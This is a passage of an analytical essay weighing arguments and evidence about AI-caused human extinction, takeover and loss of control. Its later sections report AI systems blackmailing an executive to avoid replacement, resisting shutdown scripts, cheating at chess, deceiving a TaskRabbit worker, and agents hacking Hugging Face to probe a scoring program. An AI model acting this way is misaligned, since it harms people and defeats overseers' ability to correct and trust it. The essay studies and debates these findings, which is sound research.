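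A sacrifice like Kokotajlo's is good evidence that someone is sincere, but not that they are right. The hare had nothing to gain from its false alarm either. People who leave AI companies have often worked together, read the same essays and discussed the danger with the same friends, so warnings from ten of them may be much weaker evidence than warnings from ten strangers.

### Why a motive matters for testimony but not for an argument

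When Hinton says that he is worried, he is giving testimony. His motive matters because a listener who can't judge the technical questions has to rely on his honesty and knowledge. If he instead gives premises and a conclusion, anyone can check whether the conclusion follows. For example, after 20 false alarms, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1/22 that the next alarm is real, regardless of who does the calculation.

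A speaker's motives affect how much a warning should change a listener's mind. Suppose a listener gives the danger a 10% chance of being real, and thinks an independent scientist would issue a warning with probability 50% if it is real and 10% if it isn't. The warning is five times as likely if the danger is real, so hearing it should raise the listener's odds from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 36%. Now suppose an executive would issue the warning with probability 60% whether or not the danger is real, because it helps his company. Hearing it should leave the listener's estimate at 10%.

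The executive's warning in this example isn't evidence for or against the danger. It would be evidence against the danger only if executives were more likely to warn about imaginary dangers than about real ones. Critics sometimes argue that the fear must be false because companies gain from it, but fire-alarm salesmen also gain from the fear of fires, which are a real danger.

Motives become relevant again when an argument's premises rest on testimony. If a company says that an unreleased model tried to deceive its testers, outsiders can check what would follow from this but not whether it happened. Price thinks decision-makers should ignore attacks on a messenger's character unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. In a case like this they do, and the remedy is to let independent researchers examine the model.

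The same rule must apply to people who say there is no danger. Ng runs a fund that invests in AI companies, which would suffer if governments restricted the technology. That is a reason not to take his reassurance on trust, but not a reason to ignore his point about open models. Hoes's apparent leanings make her result more credible. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that she announced her finding with a reference to "sci-fi doom". If she was biased, it was probably not in favour of people who fear extinction.

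### What the lion could check and we can't

The hare's story shows that many people can sincerely share an unfounded fear. But whoever first told it chose to make the alarm false, just as Hawking chose to make his engineers indifferent to ants. The fable is therefore no evidence that real alarms are usually false.

The hare's claim was also unusually easy to test. The hare said the Earth was already breaking up, so the lion could refute it by finding the ground intact. People who fear superintelligence are talking about a system that nobody has built. If the hare had said that a cliff would collapse within ten years, the lion would have learned little from finding it still standing. He would have had to look for cracks and know enough about cliffs to tell which ones mattered.

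## Studies of how human extinction could physically happen

Researchers can study people and the planet now, even though nobody can inspect a superintelligence. They can ask whether any physical process could kill every human, and what abilities an AI system would need to cause it.

### Why the last survivors matter

Killing everyone is much harder than killing almost everyone. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, the RAND researcher who called predictions of extinction "prophecies", points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. By that standard, even a disease that spared one person in a million would not cause extinction, since about 8,000 would survive. But those survivors would be scattered, with no power or food deliveries. Greater Tokyo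 would have about 37 of them, and they would have to find one another before they could start again. A remote community of a few thousand that never caught the disease would have a much better chance.

*Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of the possible causes, explains that a catastrophe could cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone in every environment where people live, left any survivors unable to support themselves or have children, and defeated all attempts to respond. No recorded disaster has come close. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population, by one estimate, but tens of millions of indigenous people live there today.

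Isolation can protect people even from a pandemic. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa strictly quarantined arriving ships, and nobody there died of the influenza. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship land and lost about a fifth of its people.

Survivors would still be in danger, because a small population with no industry is less able to survive another disaster. One study estimated that the chance of human extinction from natural causes is below 1 in 870,000 a year, based on how long humans and their close ancestors have lasted. That estimate is for a species spread over much of the world. It implies a risk of about 0.1% over a thousand years of rebuilding, which would be far too low for a few thousand people in one valley.

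### RAND's search for a way to do it

In 2025 Vermeer, working with an engineer and a mathematician, published "On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" for RAND. They tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether AI could kill everyone, setting aside whether it would want to. For three dangers that people often consider existential (nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change), they worked out what an AI would need to leave no survivors. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes their findings at length, though the researchers worked on paper rather than running wargames.

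On nuclear war, they considered a government that gives AI a part in launch decisions, an AI that deceives the people making those decisions, and an AI that takes control of the weapons without permission. They found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction. Vermeer explains that even if all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads went off, people are too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland.

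They were less sure about engineered disease. They wrote in the report that they could neither determine whether it was a likely extinction risk nor rule it out, while Vermeer calls it "a plausible extinction threat" in his magazine article. In both accounts, the hardest part for the AI would come after the pandemic had spread. Some communities would isolate themselves, as American Samoa did, and the AI would have to reach them when most of the people who kept its power on were dead.

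The researchers' most alarming finding was about the climate. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and somebody who deliberately released enough of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The researchers called this "a true extinction threat" and a potential falsification of their hypothesis. They added that it was unclear how AI would help, since whoever did it would have to make the gases on a huge scale and hide this from the rest of the world.

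In all three cases, they concluded, an AI would need four things:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and do not find out what it is doing;
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says that an AI would need all four to succeed, but that someone could plausibly build one with all of them, perhaps by accident. The team concluded overall that extinction by these routes is not plausible unless someone is trying to cause it, and that even then the obstacles are large. Vermeer opposes halting AI development, because people would lose its benefits to avoid a very uncertain danger. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict the most potent gases, watch for pandemics and fund research on AI safety.

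The study is only partly reassuring. Its hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The team could not rule out extinction by two of the three routes it examined. The 2025 review reaches similar conclusions on most points.

| Route | RAND study | ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way for AI to cause extinction | Unlikely to cause extinction directly, but would weaken the response to other threats |
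| Engineered disease | Undetermined; cannot rule it out | Expert estimates run from "extremely low" to 1 in 30 this century |
| Climate | Deliberate release of potent gases could do it | Direct risk from ordinary warming looks very low, though the worst cases need more study |
| Loss of control of a superhuman AI | Not examined as a separate route | The AI scenario most directly linked to extinction |

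### Whether extinction would have to be deliberate

The last row of the table shows the main difference between the two. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins mention a system that changes the Earth's environment on a large scale for its own purposes and kills everyone because it is indifferent to them. RAND's three routes are all weapons, or things someone could use as weapons, so it isn't surprising that each needed an actor who meant to kill. An AI that covered the world's farmland with its own machinery could kill everyone without meaning to, but it would need much more power than a saboteur because it would already have to control most of the world's land.

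Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, also deny that the machine must be hostile. They analyse how one failure might lead to another, and insist that someone who predicts extinction must explain why rescue, adaptation and recovery would all fail. They distinguish extinction from a collapse that survivors can never reverse and from permanent disempowerment. Their formula for the total risk of these three outcomes is

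total risk = *P*(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + *P*(one of the three outcomes without a catastrophe),

where *Q* is the probability that humanity avoids all three after a catastrophe. They offer no estimates, so here are some invented ones. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe, and humanity has a 95% chance of coming through it. That contributes 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. If there is also a 2% chance that people lose control gradually, with no catastrophe at all, the total is 2.5%, and four-fifths of it comes from a route that a study of weapons would miss.

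The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit that warns the public about such dangers, makes a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that an AI could take control first and would then have as long as it liked to cause extinction by any means it chose. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in a country they want to control. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's population of nine million.

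The 0.01% figure is too low because it leaves out more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died in the invasion, but including them raises it only to about 0.04%. The Observatory is right that control takes far less killing than extinction does. But Germany also had an occupying army and Dutch officials who kept working under the occupation. An AI would need its own soldiers, robots or collaborators, and the Observatory says little about how it would get them beyond manipulating or paying people. An AI already in control would also no longer need to kill people to win, so extinction would depend on whether it had some other reason to get rid of them.

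### Misuse and military escalation

AI could cause a disaster without rebelling. The simplest way is misuse, in which an AI does exactly what a malicious person asks. Swoboda and colleagues describe the worry that AI gives more people access to the expert knowledge needed for biological and chemical weapons. Few people want to kill everybody, but some groups have held nearly apocalyptic beliefs. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to use anthrax as a weapon, and in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people by releasing a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway. Its biological attacks killed nobody, even though it had plenty of money and trained scientists.

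An AI might have no goal of killing everyone, but a person misusing it could. However, the attackers would probably die in the pandemic they started, or lose the means to travel, and then nobody would go after the communities that had isolated themselves. Misuse could therefore kill an enormous number of people but would very probably leave survivors. To cause extinction, the attackers would need an AI that could kill the survivors without their help, and such an AI would be dangerous no matter who had started it.

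Military escalation requires even less malice. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that states will inevitably develop AI agents that plan and carry out cyberattacks on their own, and that these create "a credible pathway to catastrophic risk". An attack on power and water supplies could kill enough people to be a catastrophe without threatening the species. The paper's proposed defences include backup systems that do not depend on computers.

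Nuclear escalation would be worse. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were approaching, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. An automated system might have acted on the warning immediately. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, by other RAND researchers, nevertheless argues that AI is unlikely to start a major war directly, because leaders usually try to contain crises and nuclear weapons still deter attack. That reassurance depends on leaders having time to think, which faster automated responses would take away.

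One group of modellers estimates that a nuclear war between Russia and the United States could kill over five billion people, mostly because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Another group expects much less smoke. Even the higher estimate leaves about three billion survivors, so such a war would fall well short of extinction.

### Gradual disempowerment

"Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a route to human extinction that involves no attack. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that mistreats all of these people eventually runs short of money or cannot enforce its orders.

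If AI systems did each job better and more cheaply, a company that kept its human staff would lose business to one that didn't. The government would collect more of its revenue from companies that run on machines and less from wages. It would no longer need many people to fight or keep records, so a strike or a mutiny would no longer threaten it. People might try to protect themselves through politics, but the companies with the most money would have more influence over the law, and AI systems would produce much of what voters read. All of this could happen without any fighting, and each decision to use a machine may be sensible on its own.

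Oil-rich states offer a partial test of what happens when governments need less from their citizens. Many governments that live on oil revenue are unresponsive and authoritarian. Norway, an exception, was already a democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it put much of the revenue into a fund for the public. Its experience suggests that good institutions can survive after a government stops needing its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, police and oil industry, and in Kulveit's scenario nobody would be needed for any of that.

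This route leads first to disempowerment, in which people might still live comfortably. Extinction would take a further step, such as machines outbidding people for land and energy until people could no longer feed themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing over decisions isn't enough to make even disempowerment permanent, because people often delegate work and later take it back. Anyone claiming that the loss would be permanent has to explain why people couldn't reverse it. For instance, nobody might remember how to do the work, or a country might depend on the machines for food and so could hardly use its legal right to switch them off.

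### Whether the danger is human frailty

People cause or allow all of these disasters, which lends some support to the earlier argument that AI is dangerous only in combination with human frailty, and that AI takeovers therefore need little study. The frailties include a designer's failure to foresee what a system will do, a user's misplaced trust in it, and a regulator's favouritism towards an industry. The argument is most persuasive about military escalation, where a rule that keeps people in charge of nuclear launches is worth having however capable AI becomes.

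Swoboda and colleagues doubt that frailty is always necessary. They imagine separate groups of researchers who each act sensibly, but whose discoveries become dangerous when someone combines them. A critic could call the lack of coordination a frailty, but that would stretch the word to cover every technological accident. They also doubt that people can overcome their frailties well enough, especially if they get only one chance with a superintelligence. Leading experts such as Hinton and Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who dismisses the danger, disagree so widely that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong.

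They conclude that the argument contains an important truth, because people could prevent many serious risks from AI by guarding against familiar human limitations, but that it doesn't show that studying takeovers is unnecessary. This seems right. Even honest and careful engineers don't yet know how to give an AI exactly the goals they intend, and learning how requires the research that people would cut if they accepted the argument.

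### Who would keep the power on

An AI that killed everyone today would soon stop working, because the chips it runs on need electricity, cooling and replacement parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Hardware faults caused most of them. Automated software restarted the training in nearly every case, but people still had to replace broken equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on thousands of suppliers.

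In their *Noema* essay, Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that a superintelligence would try to preserve humanity because it would depend on people. They wrote that people are as fundamental to AI's existence as "oxygen-producing plants are to ours". The comparison is less comforting than they intended, because people need plants and have still cleared about a third of the world's forests since the last ice age. An AI that depended on human labour would have a reason to protect enough workers to keep the mines and power stations going, which might be a great many. That reason would not extend to everyone else, and it would disappear once machines could do the work.

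The difficulty of laboratory biology is another limit, as the computer scientist Eric Xing, president of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, argued in September 2026. A program can suggest an experiment in seconds, but cells take time to grow and someone has to do the physical work. Aum Shinrikyo's failures support his argument. The objection is strongest against scenarios in which an AI goes from an idea to a catastrophe within days, and weaker against an AI that has years and can learn from failed experiments.

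One of the two main replies from people who expect an AI takeover is that the AI would use human helpers. According to The Spectator, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky accept in their book that a new superintelligence would probably need people at first, and say that it might manipulate them. The magazine describes a 2002 experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a box and typed messages to a person who had been warned not to let it out. He had two hours and nothing of value to offer, and at least two of his gatekeepers released him. He later played three more games for higher stakes and lost two of them. The games show that some people can be talked into releasing him, but not how often a superintelligence would succeed, and he has never published the conversations that would show how he did it. Helpers would also not need to know what they were helping with, since an AI with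 money could pay thousands of people for small and apparently harmless tasks.

The other reply is that people will build the AI a replacement workforce. In the darker ending of "AI 2027", the scenario mentioned earlier, the American government lets AI systems run robot factories because it fears falling behind China. The systems cooperate for years and kill people only when robots can do everything people used to do. Some factories already run with very few staff. The Japanese company Fanuc has robots that build other robots, and they can reportedly work unsupervised for as long as a month. But people still bring in parts that other people made, and no group of machines can yet carry out every step from mining raw materials to making chips.

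According to these replies, the dependence is temporary, which affects when the danger could arise more than whether it exists. A scenario in which everyone dies by 2030 requires replacing nearly all industrial labour in about four years, while a scenario set in 2060 allows decades for it.

### Checkpoints

Swoboda and colleagues describe what they call the checkpoints argument. According to this argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. People would have to decide to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy and give it access to dangerous weapons, and they would have to be unable to switch it off. Because people can intervene at each checkpoint, they can prevent the catastrophe if they make the right decisions.

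Pinker says the way to deal with an all-powerful, tamper-proof doomsday computer is not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, though he was mainly worried about malicious users.

Swoboda and colleagues are unconvinced by the checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence. A system far better than people at planning and persuasion could earn money on financial markets, shape public opinion and acquire resources without anyone giving them to it. It could also behave well until people could no longer intervene. A checkpoint protects people only if they can tell that they have reached it, and if a deceptive system passes every test, its makers will mistake warning signs for successes.

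Sienicki and Sienicki point out that to use an off switch, people usually have to detect a problem, understand it, decide what to do and then act, and a delay at any stage can make the switch useless. Switching off one copy may leave others running, and the shutdown itself may be very disruptive. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, which led airlines to cancel thousands of flights and hospitals to postpone operations. A government that had to cause that much disruption on purpose would want to be very sure that the danger was real. But Sienicki and Sienicki think good preparation helps a lot. Automatic limits can stop a system before anyone understands what is wrong with it, and a country with working backups can switch it off with less disruption.

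Present systems do not seem to have passed the later checkpoints. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites that year's International AI Safety Report, which found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would first need to get much better at abilities such as planning over long periods, hiding their actions and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that AI agents have recently acted on their own in harmful ways.

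Competition between developers is a problem even at the early checkpoints, where no AI needs to deceive anyone. Suppose ten companies reach the point where a careful developer would stop, and each has a 90% chance of stopping. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten stop is about 35% (0.9^10), so at least one would probably carry on. In practice, a company might stop because its rivals had, or carry on because they hadn't.

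*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers several ways governments might handle this competition. It finds the risk acceptable in only one, in which countries build the means to halt dangerous AI work and agree to use them. Few governments would accept such a strict standard. But the report addresses the checkpoints argument more seriously than many people who use it to reassure others, because it considers who would have the authority to stop a project and whether they could do it.

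The conclusion that people *can* prevent a catastrophe is true, at least for now. But it is reassuring only if we also assume they will, and the checkpoints are not evidence for that.

### What it proves when nobody can name a route

Sceptics often say that the risk of extinction isn't credible unless there is a credible way it could happen. Yudkowsky and others reply with an analogy to chess, in which a novice can be confident that she will lose to a much stronger player even though she can't name the move that will beat her.

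The sceptics' inference depends on how good the search was. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that some workable route to extinction exists, and then a team looks for one and finds nothing. Your estimate should fall to about 9% if the team had a 90% chance of finding a route that existed, but only to about 41% if it had a 30% chance. Three researchers who examine three familiar dangers are probably closer to the 30% case, particularly if the attacker would be much cleverer than they are. RAND's team also judged that deliberately heating the planet could kill everyone, so its search did find a possible route.

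The chess comparison has solid numbers behind it. Under the rating system that chess players use, a player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)),

where *d* is the number of points by which the opponent's rating exceeds hers. A novice rated 800 who plays a grandmaster rated 2,800 has an expected score of about one in 100,000. The formula is unreliable for gaps as large as this, but nobody doubts who would win, and nobody needs to know the moves.

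We can make that prediction because people have played millions of games and because both players start with the same pieces. Neither is true of a conflict between humans and an AI. Skill also can't save a lost position. A beginner who has learned how to checkmate with a king and queen against a lone king will beat the best chess program from that position, and a careful child can always draw at noughts and crosses. An AI with no factories and no human helpers is in something like the position of the lone king. The comparison is therefore a good answer to people who say a superintelligence can't win because they can't think how it would. It doesn't answer people who say the AI lacks the resources to win, or show that the AI could win by killing everyone.

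The Spanish conquest of Mexico gives some support to both sides. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztecs would have struggled to name a credible way for so few men to destroy an empire of millions. They could hardly have predicted smallpox, which nobody in Mexico had ever seen, and they might have underestimated how many of the empire's local enemies would join the Spaniards. The Aztec capital fell two years later. However, the Spaniards did not plan the epidemic, so it is not an example of superior intelligence finding a method of attack that its victims could not foresee. The Aztecs also did not die out, and more than a million people in Mexico still speak their language.

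The lack of a scenario for human extinction is poor evidence that humans would keep control of AI, because they could lose it without many people dying and in ways that nobody has listed. It is better evidence against extinction by a near date, because the obstacles to killing everyone are physical and fairly well understood. Someone who predicts that AI will kill every human by 2030 need not name the weapon, but should be able to explain how people on islands that close their harbours would die, and how power stations would be repaired with no people left.

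## What tests and incidents with real AI systems show

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic began the dispute of September 2026. He later admitted that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" in which AI ends humanity, according to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*. Some critics think it is a bigger problem that nobody could test the claim even if it were detailed.

### The charge that nobody can test the claim

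In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that scientific claims need falsifiability "precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be false. In the same article, Nate Soares answers that the details don't matter, because a self-improving AI would find methods humans can't imagine. The computer scientist Eric Xing calls this "handwaving". He thinks it is fine in a debate but not as a basis for legislation, which needs measurable evidence.

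Khlaaf's complaint fits some of the September claims. Even if everyone is alive in 2031, it may still be true that AI "could" have killed them. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance within a decade is about as hard to refute, since it allows up to a 90% chance that this doesn't happen.

Barnett and colleagues argued at length in November 2025 that Yudkowsky and Soares explain each new finding only after it arrives. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about weaker systems, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a murderous superintelligence as proof. Millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because a company trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that by the same reasoning, you could suspect a coworker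 who brings homemade cookies to the office of trying to poison everyone.

We trust the colleague because we know a lot about how people turn out, and because a colleague who wanted to poison the office could already have done it. Neither reason applies to AI. S.K., a commenter who answered the essay point by point, says that no known model could take over or survive without people, and that none would gain anything by trying. So a shrewd system with terrible goals might behave the same for now as a system with good ones. But a system with terrible goals and poor judgement might try too early, so it is some reassurance that nobody has caught one trying.

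If Yudkowsky and Soares count bad behaviour by AI systems as evidence for their theory, they must count good behaviour as evidence against it. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that present training methods produce dangerous goals. You expect a 40% chance of seeing a certain kind of misbehaviour if they do, and a 20% chance if they don't. Seeing it should raise your estimate to 67%, so not seeing it has to lower it, to 43%.

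The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists six kinds of case as signs of "alien drives", including models that blackmailed, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues object that these are human vices, and that Hitler was a human being. S.K. offers a stranger example, a persona of GPT-4o that was obsessed with spirals and got users to post about it online. But a theory of "human drives" is about as hard to refute as one of alien drives, because people have done almost every harmful thing imaginable. Human drives would not be very reassuring either. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay on the Effective Altruism Forum remarked that a single superintelligent human could also be a disaster, probably out of selfishness.

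An observation can test two theories against each other only where they predict different things. The spread of AI agents is evidence against the view that AI would remain a passive tool. It doesn't help decide between Yudkowsky and an optimist who also expected powerful agents but thinks they will be safe, because the two may predict much the same events until very late. The optimist's forecast is therefore as hard to check as the pessimist's, and near certainty is hard to justify on either side.

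Researchers can't safely test whether advanced AI could destroy humanity, but they can test many of the premises behind that conclusion. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) argues that researchers can analyze the risk without past cases to count, by investigating mechanisms and testing components. Experiments and incidents bear on three of the components: whether AI systems pursue goals that diverge from their instructions, whether they can act effectively in the world, and whether safeguards fail to stop them.

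### Blackmail at a fictional company

In a 2025 study published by Anthropic, Aengus Lynch and colleagues had 16 models from several developers handle email at an invented company. A model could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's assigned goal and the company's plans, most models never misbehaved.

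Unlike ordinary office work, the scenario put strong pressure on the model and closed off other ways of reaching its goal, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how often an AI assistant would blackmail a real employer. The researchers had said this was a stress test, in which people look for failures on purpose. The study still shows that such blackmail is possible, which refutes the claim that a model always behaves as its makers intend.

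Another explanation is that the models recognised the scenario as fiction and played the part it seemed to call for. The study has some evidence against this. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in about 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in about 7% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. If it had only been playing a part, we would expect more blackmail in the runs where it said it was being tested. However, the researchers did not control whether the model called the scenario real or a test, and whatever led it to call a scenario real might also have led it to blackmail.

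### Models that avoided being shut down

In a simpler experiment at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies whether people can keep control of AI, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and went on to later problems 88% to 95% of the time.

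Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate at which they resisted shutdown to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2% only when the researchers wrote that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

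Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, suspected that the models were confused about what people wanted, because their instructions were to finish the problems and also to let themselves be shut down before they could finish. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* describes how the team rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through each of these versions 1,000 times.

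| What the model was told | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down only after finishing the task | 100% |

The team counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including looking at a file or handing in the answers early, so Gemini didn't necessarily sabotage the 93% of runs it failed. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time, over 500 runs each. In a third of the runs where Gemini failed to comply in the original version, it wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle.

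The team concluded that the test shows a risk of accidents, in which unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended, and gives little evidence of a drive to survive. They allowed that resistance might return in a different setting or a larger sample. Even if a system never fails in 1,000 runs, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or about 3,000 failures in a million runs.

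David Thorstad gives four reasons why Palisade's results don't show a catastrophic danger. Nothing in the task would have done serious harm. The results come from one study of one task. Most of the persistent resistance came from a single model, which other researchers already considered unusually risky. And the resistance disappeared when Google DeepMind gave clearer instructions. The last reason is weaker than he suggests, because Google DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, the model Palisade found hardest to correct.

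A critic commenting on Google DeepMind's post argued that the more mundane explanation is still worrying. A model can avoid shutdown to finish its maths problems without fearing death, just as Omohundro's chess robot could. Clear instructions can prevent a specific unwanted action like this only if someone anticipates it.

One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied by distinguishing two kinds of instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, a model avoids shutdown because being shut down would interrupt its assigned task. In the general kind, training has made the model preserve itself whatever its task. He thought the narrow kind, together with ordinary obedience, explained everything in the experiment.

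He seems right about the experiment, and the critic seems right that the argument for catastrophe requires only the narrow kind. But the argument also requires AI to follow the reasoning when it conflicts with what people want, and in these models a clear instruction usually overrode it. The critic expects this to change as companies train AI on longer tasks, which later versions of the same test could check.

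### What the chimpanzees showed

Twelve researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI for dangers, sharply criticise such experiments in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025). They examine the evidence for "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, and compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

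The psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee, Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which people took as evidence of real linguistic creativity. But nobody had worked out how often she would produce an apt pair of signs by chance. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to succeed with a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky, reviewed videos of every session and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's most famous sentence used 16 signs to ask repeatedly for an orange. He had apparently learned that if he kept signing, somebody would feed him. The research lost its funding after Terrace published his results.

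Summerfield and colleagues see the same reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In one of the best-known stories, GPT-4 pretended to be blind so that a worker hired through the website TaskRabbit would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Summerfield and colleagues also find that studies often lack proper comparisons. In one experiment, models played chess against a powerful program, and o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which is clearly cheating. But the researchers' definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which might just have been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a harmless equivalent of the shutdown tests, in which someone tells a model to recommend one dessert and also tells it that another is better.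 The model may waver between the two. Nobody would call that a threat to humanity, although the instructions conflict in the same way.

Summerfield and colleagues' last complaint is that researchers describe models as "pretending" or "willing" to do harm. They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone offstage. Researchers in the field have accepted much of the criticism about controls, but they defend the language because people deal with a model's usual persona, and that persona's aims affect what the model does. The actor comparison is also less reassuring once companies give a model real tools, because a model playing a blackmailer could have access to a working email account, while an actor's gun is only a prop.

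The comparison with apes shows that intelligent, well-meaning researchers can find what they hope or fear to find, and that careful records and a rival hypothesis can expose the mistake. It doesn't show that the AI researchers are mistaken. Summerfield and colleagues say that scheming is possible in principle, and that they want better evidence because they take the danger seriously. AI systems are much easier to study than chimpanzees, because a researcher can run the same test a thousand times and change one sentence. Google DeepMind's team tested shutdown behaviour this way, as Terrace had tried to do with sign language.

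Terrace's explanation that Nim only wanted the orange undercut the claim that apes could use grammar. But when the question is whether an AI system is safe, a system that produces whatever gets rewarded is a good example of what people fear. Summerfield and colleagues note the resemblance to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its makers intended.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

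The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also taking a test, this time of their hacking skills, but they attacked a real company. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

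On this account, the agents broke into another company's computers to get something much closer to Nim's orange, and they showed no sign of wanting to survive or to rule anybody. This supports the premise that a system can pursue an aim in ways its makers never intended and would have forbidden. It gives less support to the idea that training by itself produces grand ambitions.

TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* interprets the incident as a program imitating hacker games and getting past shoddy security. The article calls this "extremely bad" but denies that it shows the program has a mind. That may be so, but the harm to Hugging Face was the same either way. Blaming poor security also concedes the third premise, since an AI system can do more harm if the safeguards around it are weak.

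People detected the intrusion and stopped it, but not quickly. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. A week is soon enough to identify agents that are gathering information about a scoring program, but it might be too late if they were trying to copy themselves somewhere their developers couldn't reach.

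Most runs of AI agents are uneventful. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. The other 112 runs, or 92%, had none. That is still a poor record for a system that people use in large numbers. If each run had an independent 8% chance of an unsanctioned action, a company that ran 30 agents would have about a 92% chance of at least one. Most such actions could still be trivial, so their severity matters more than their number.

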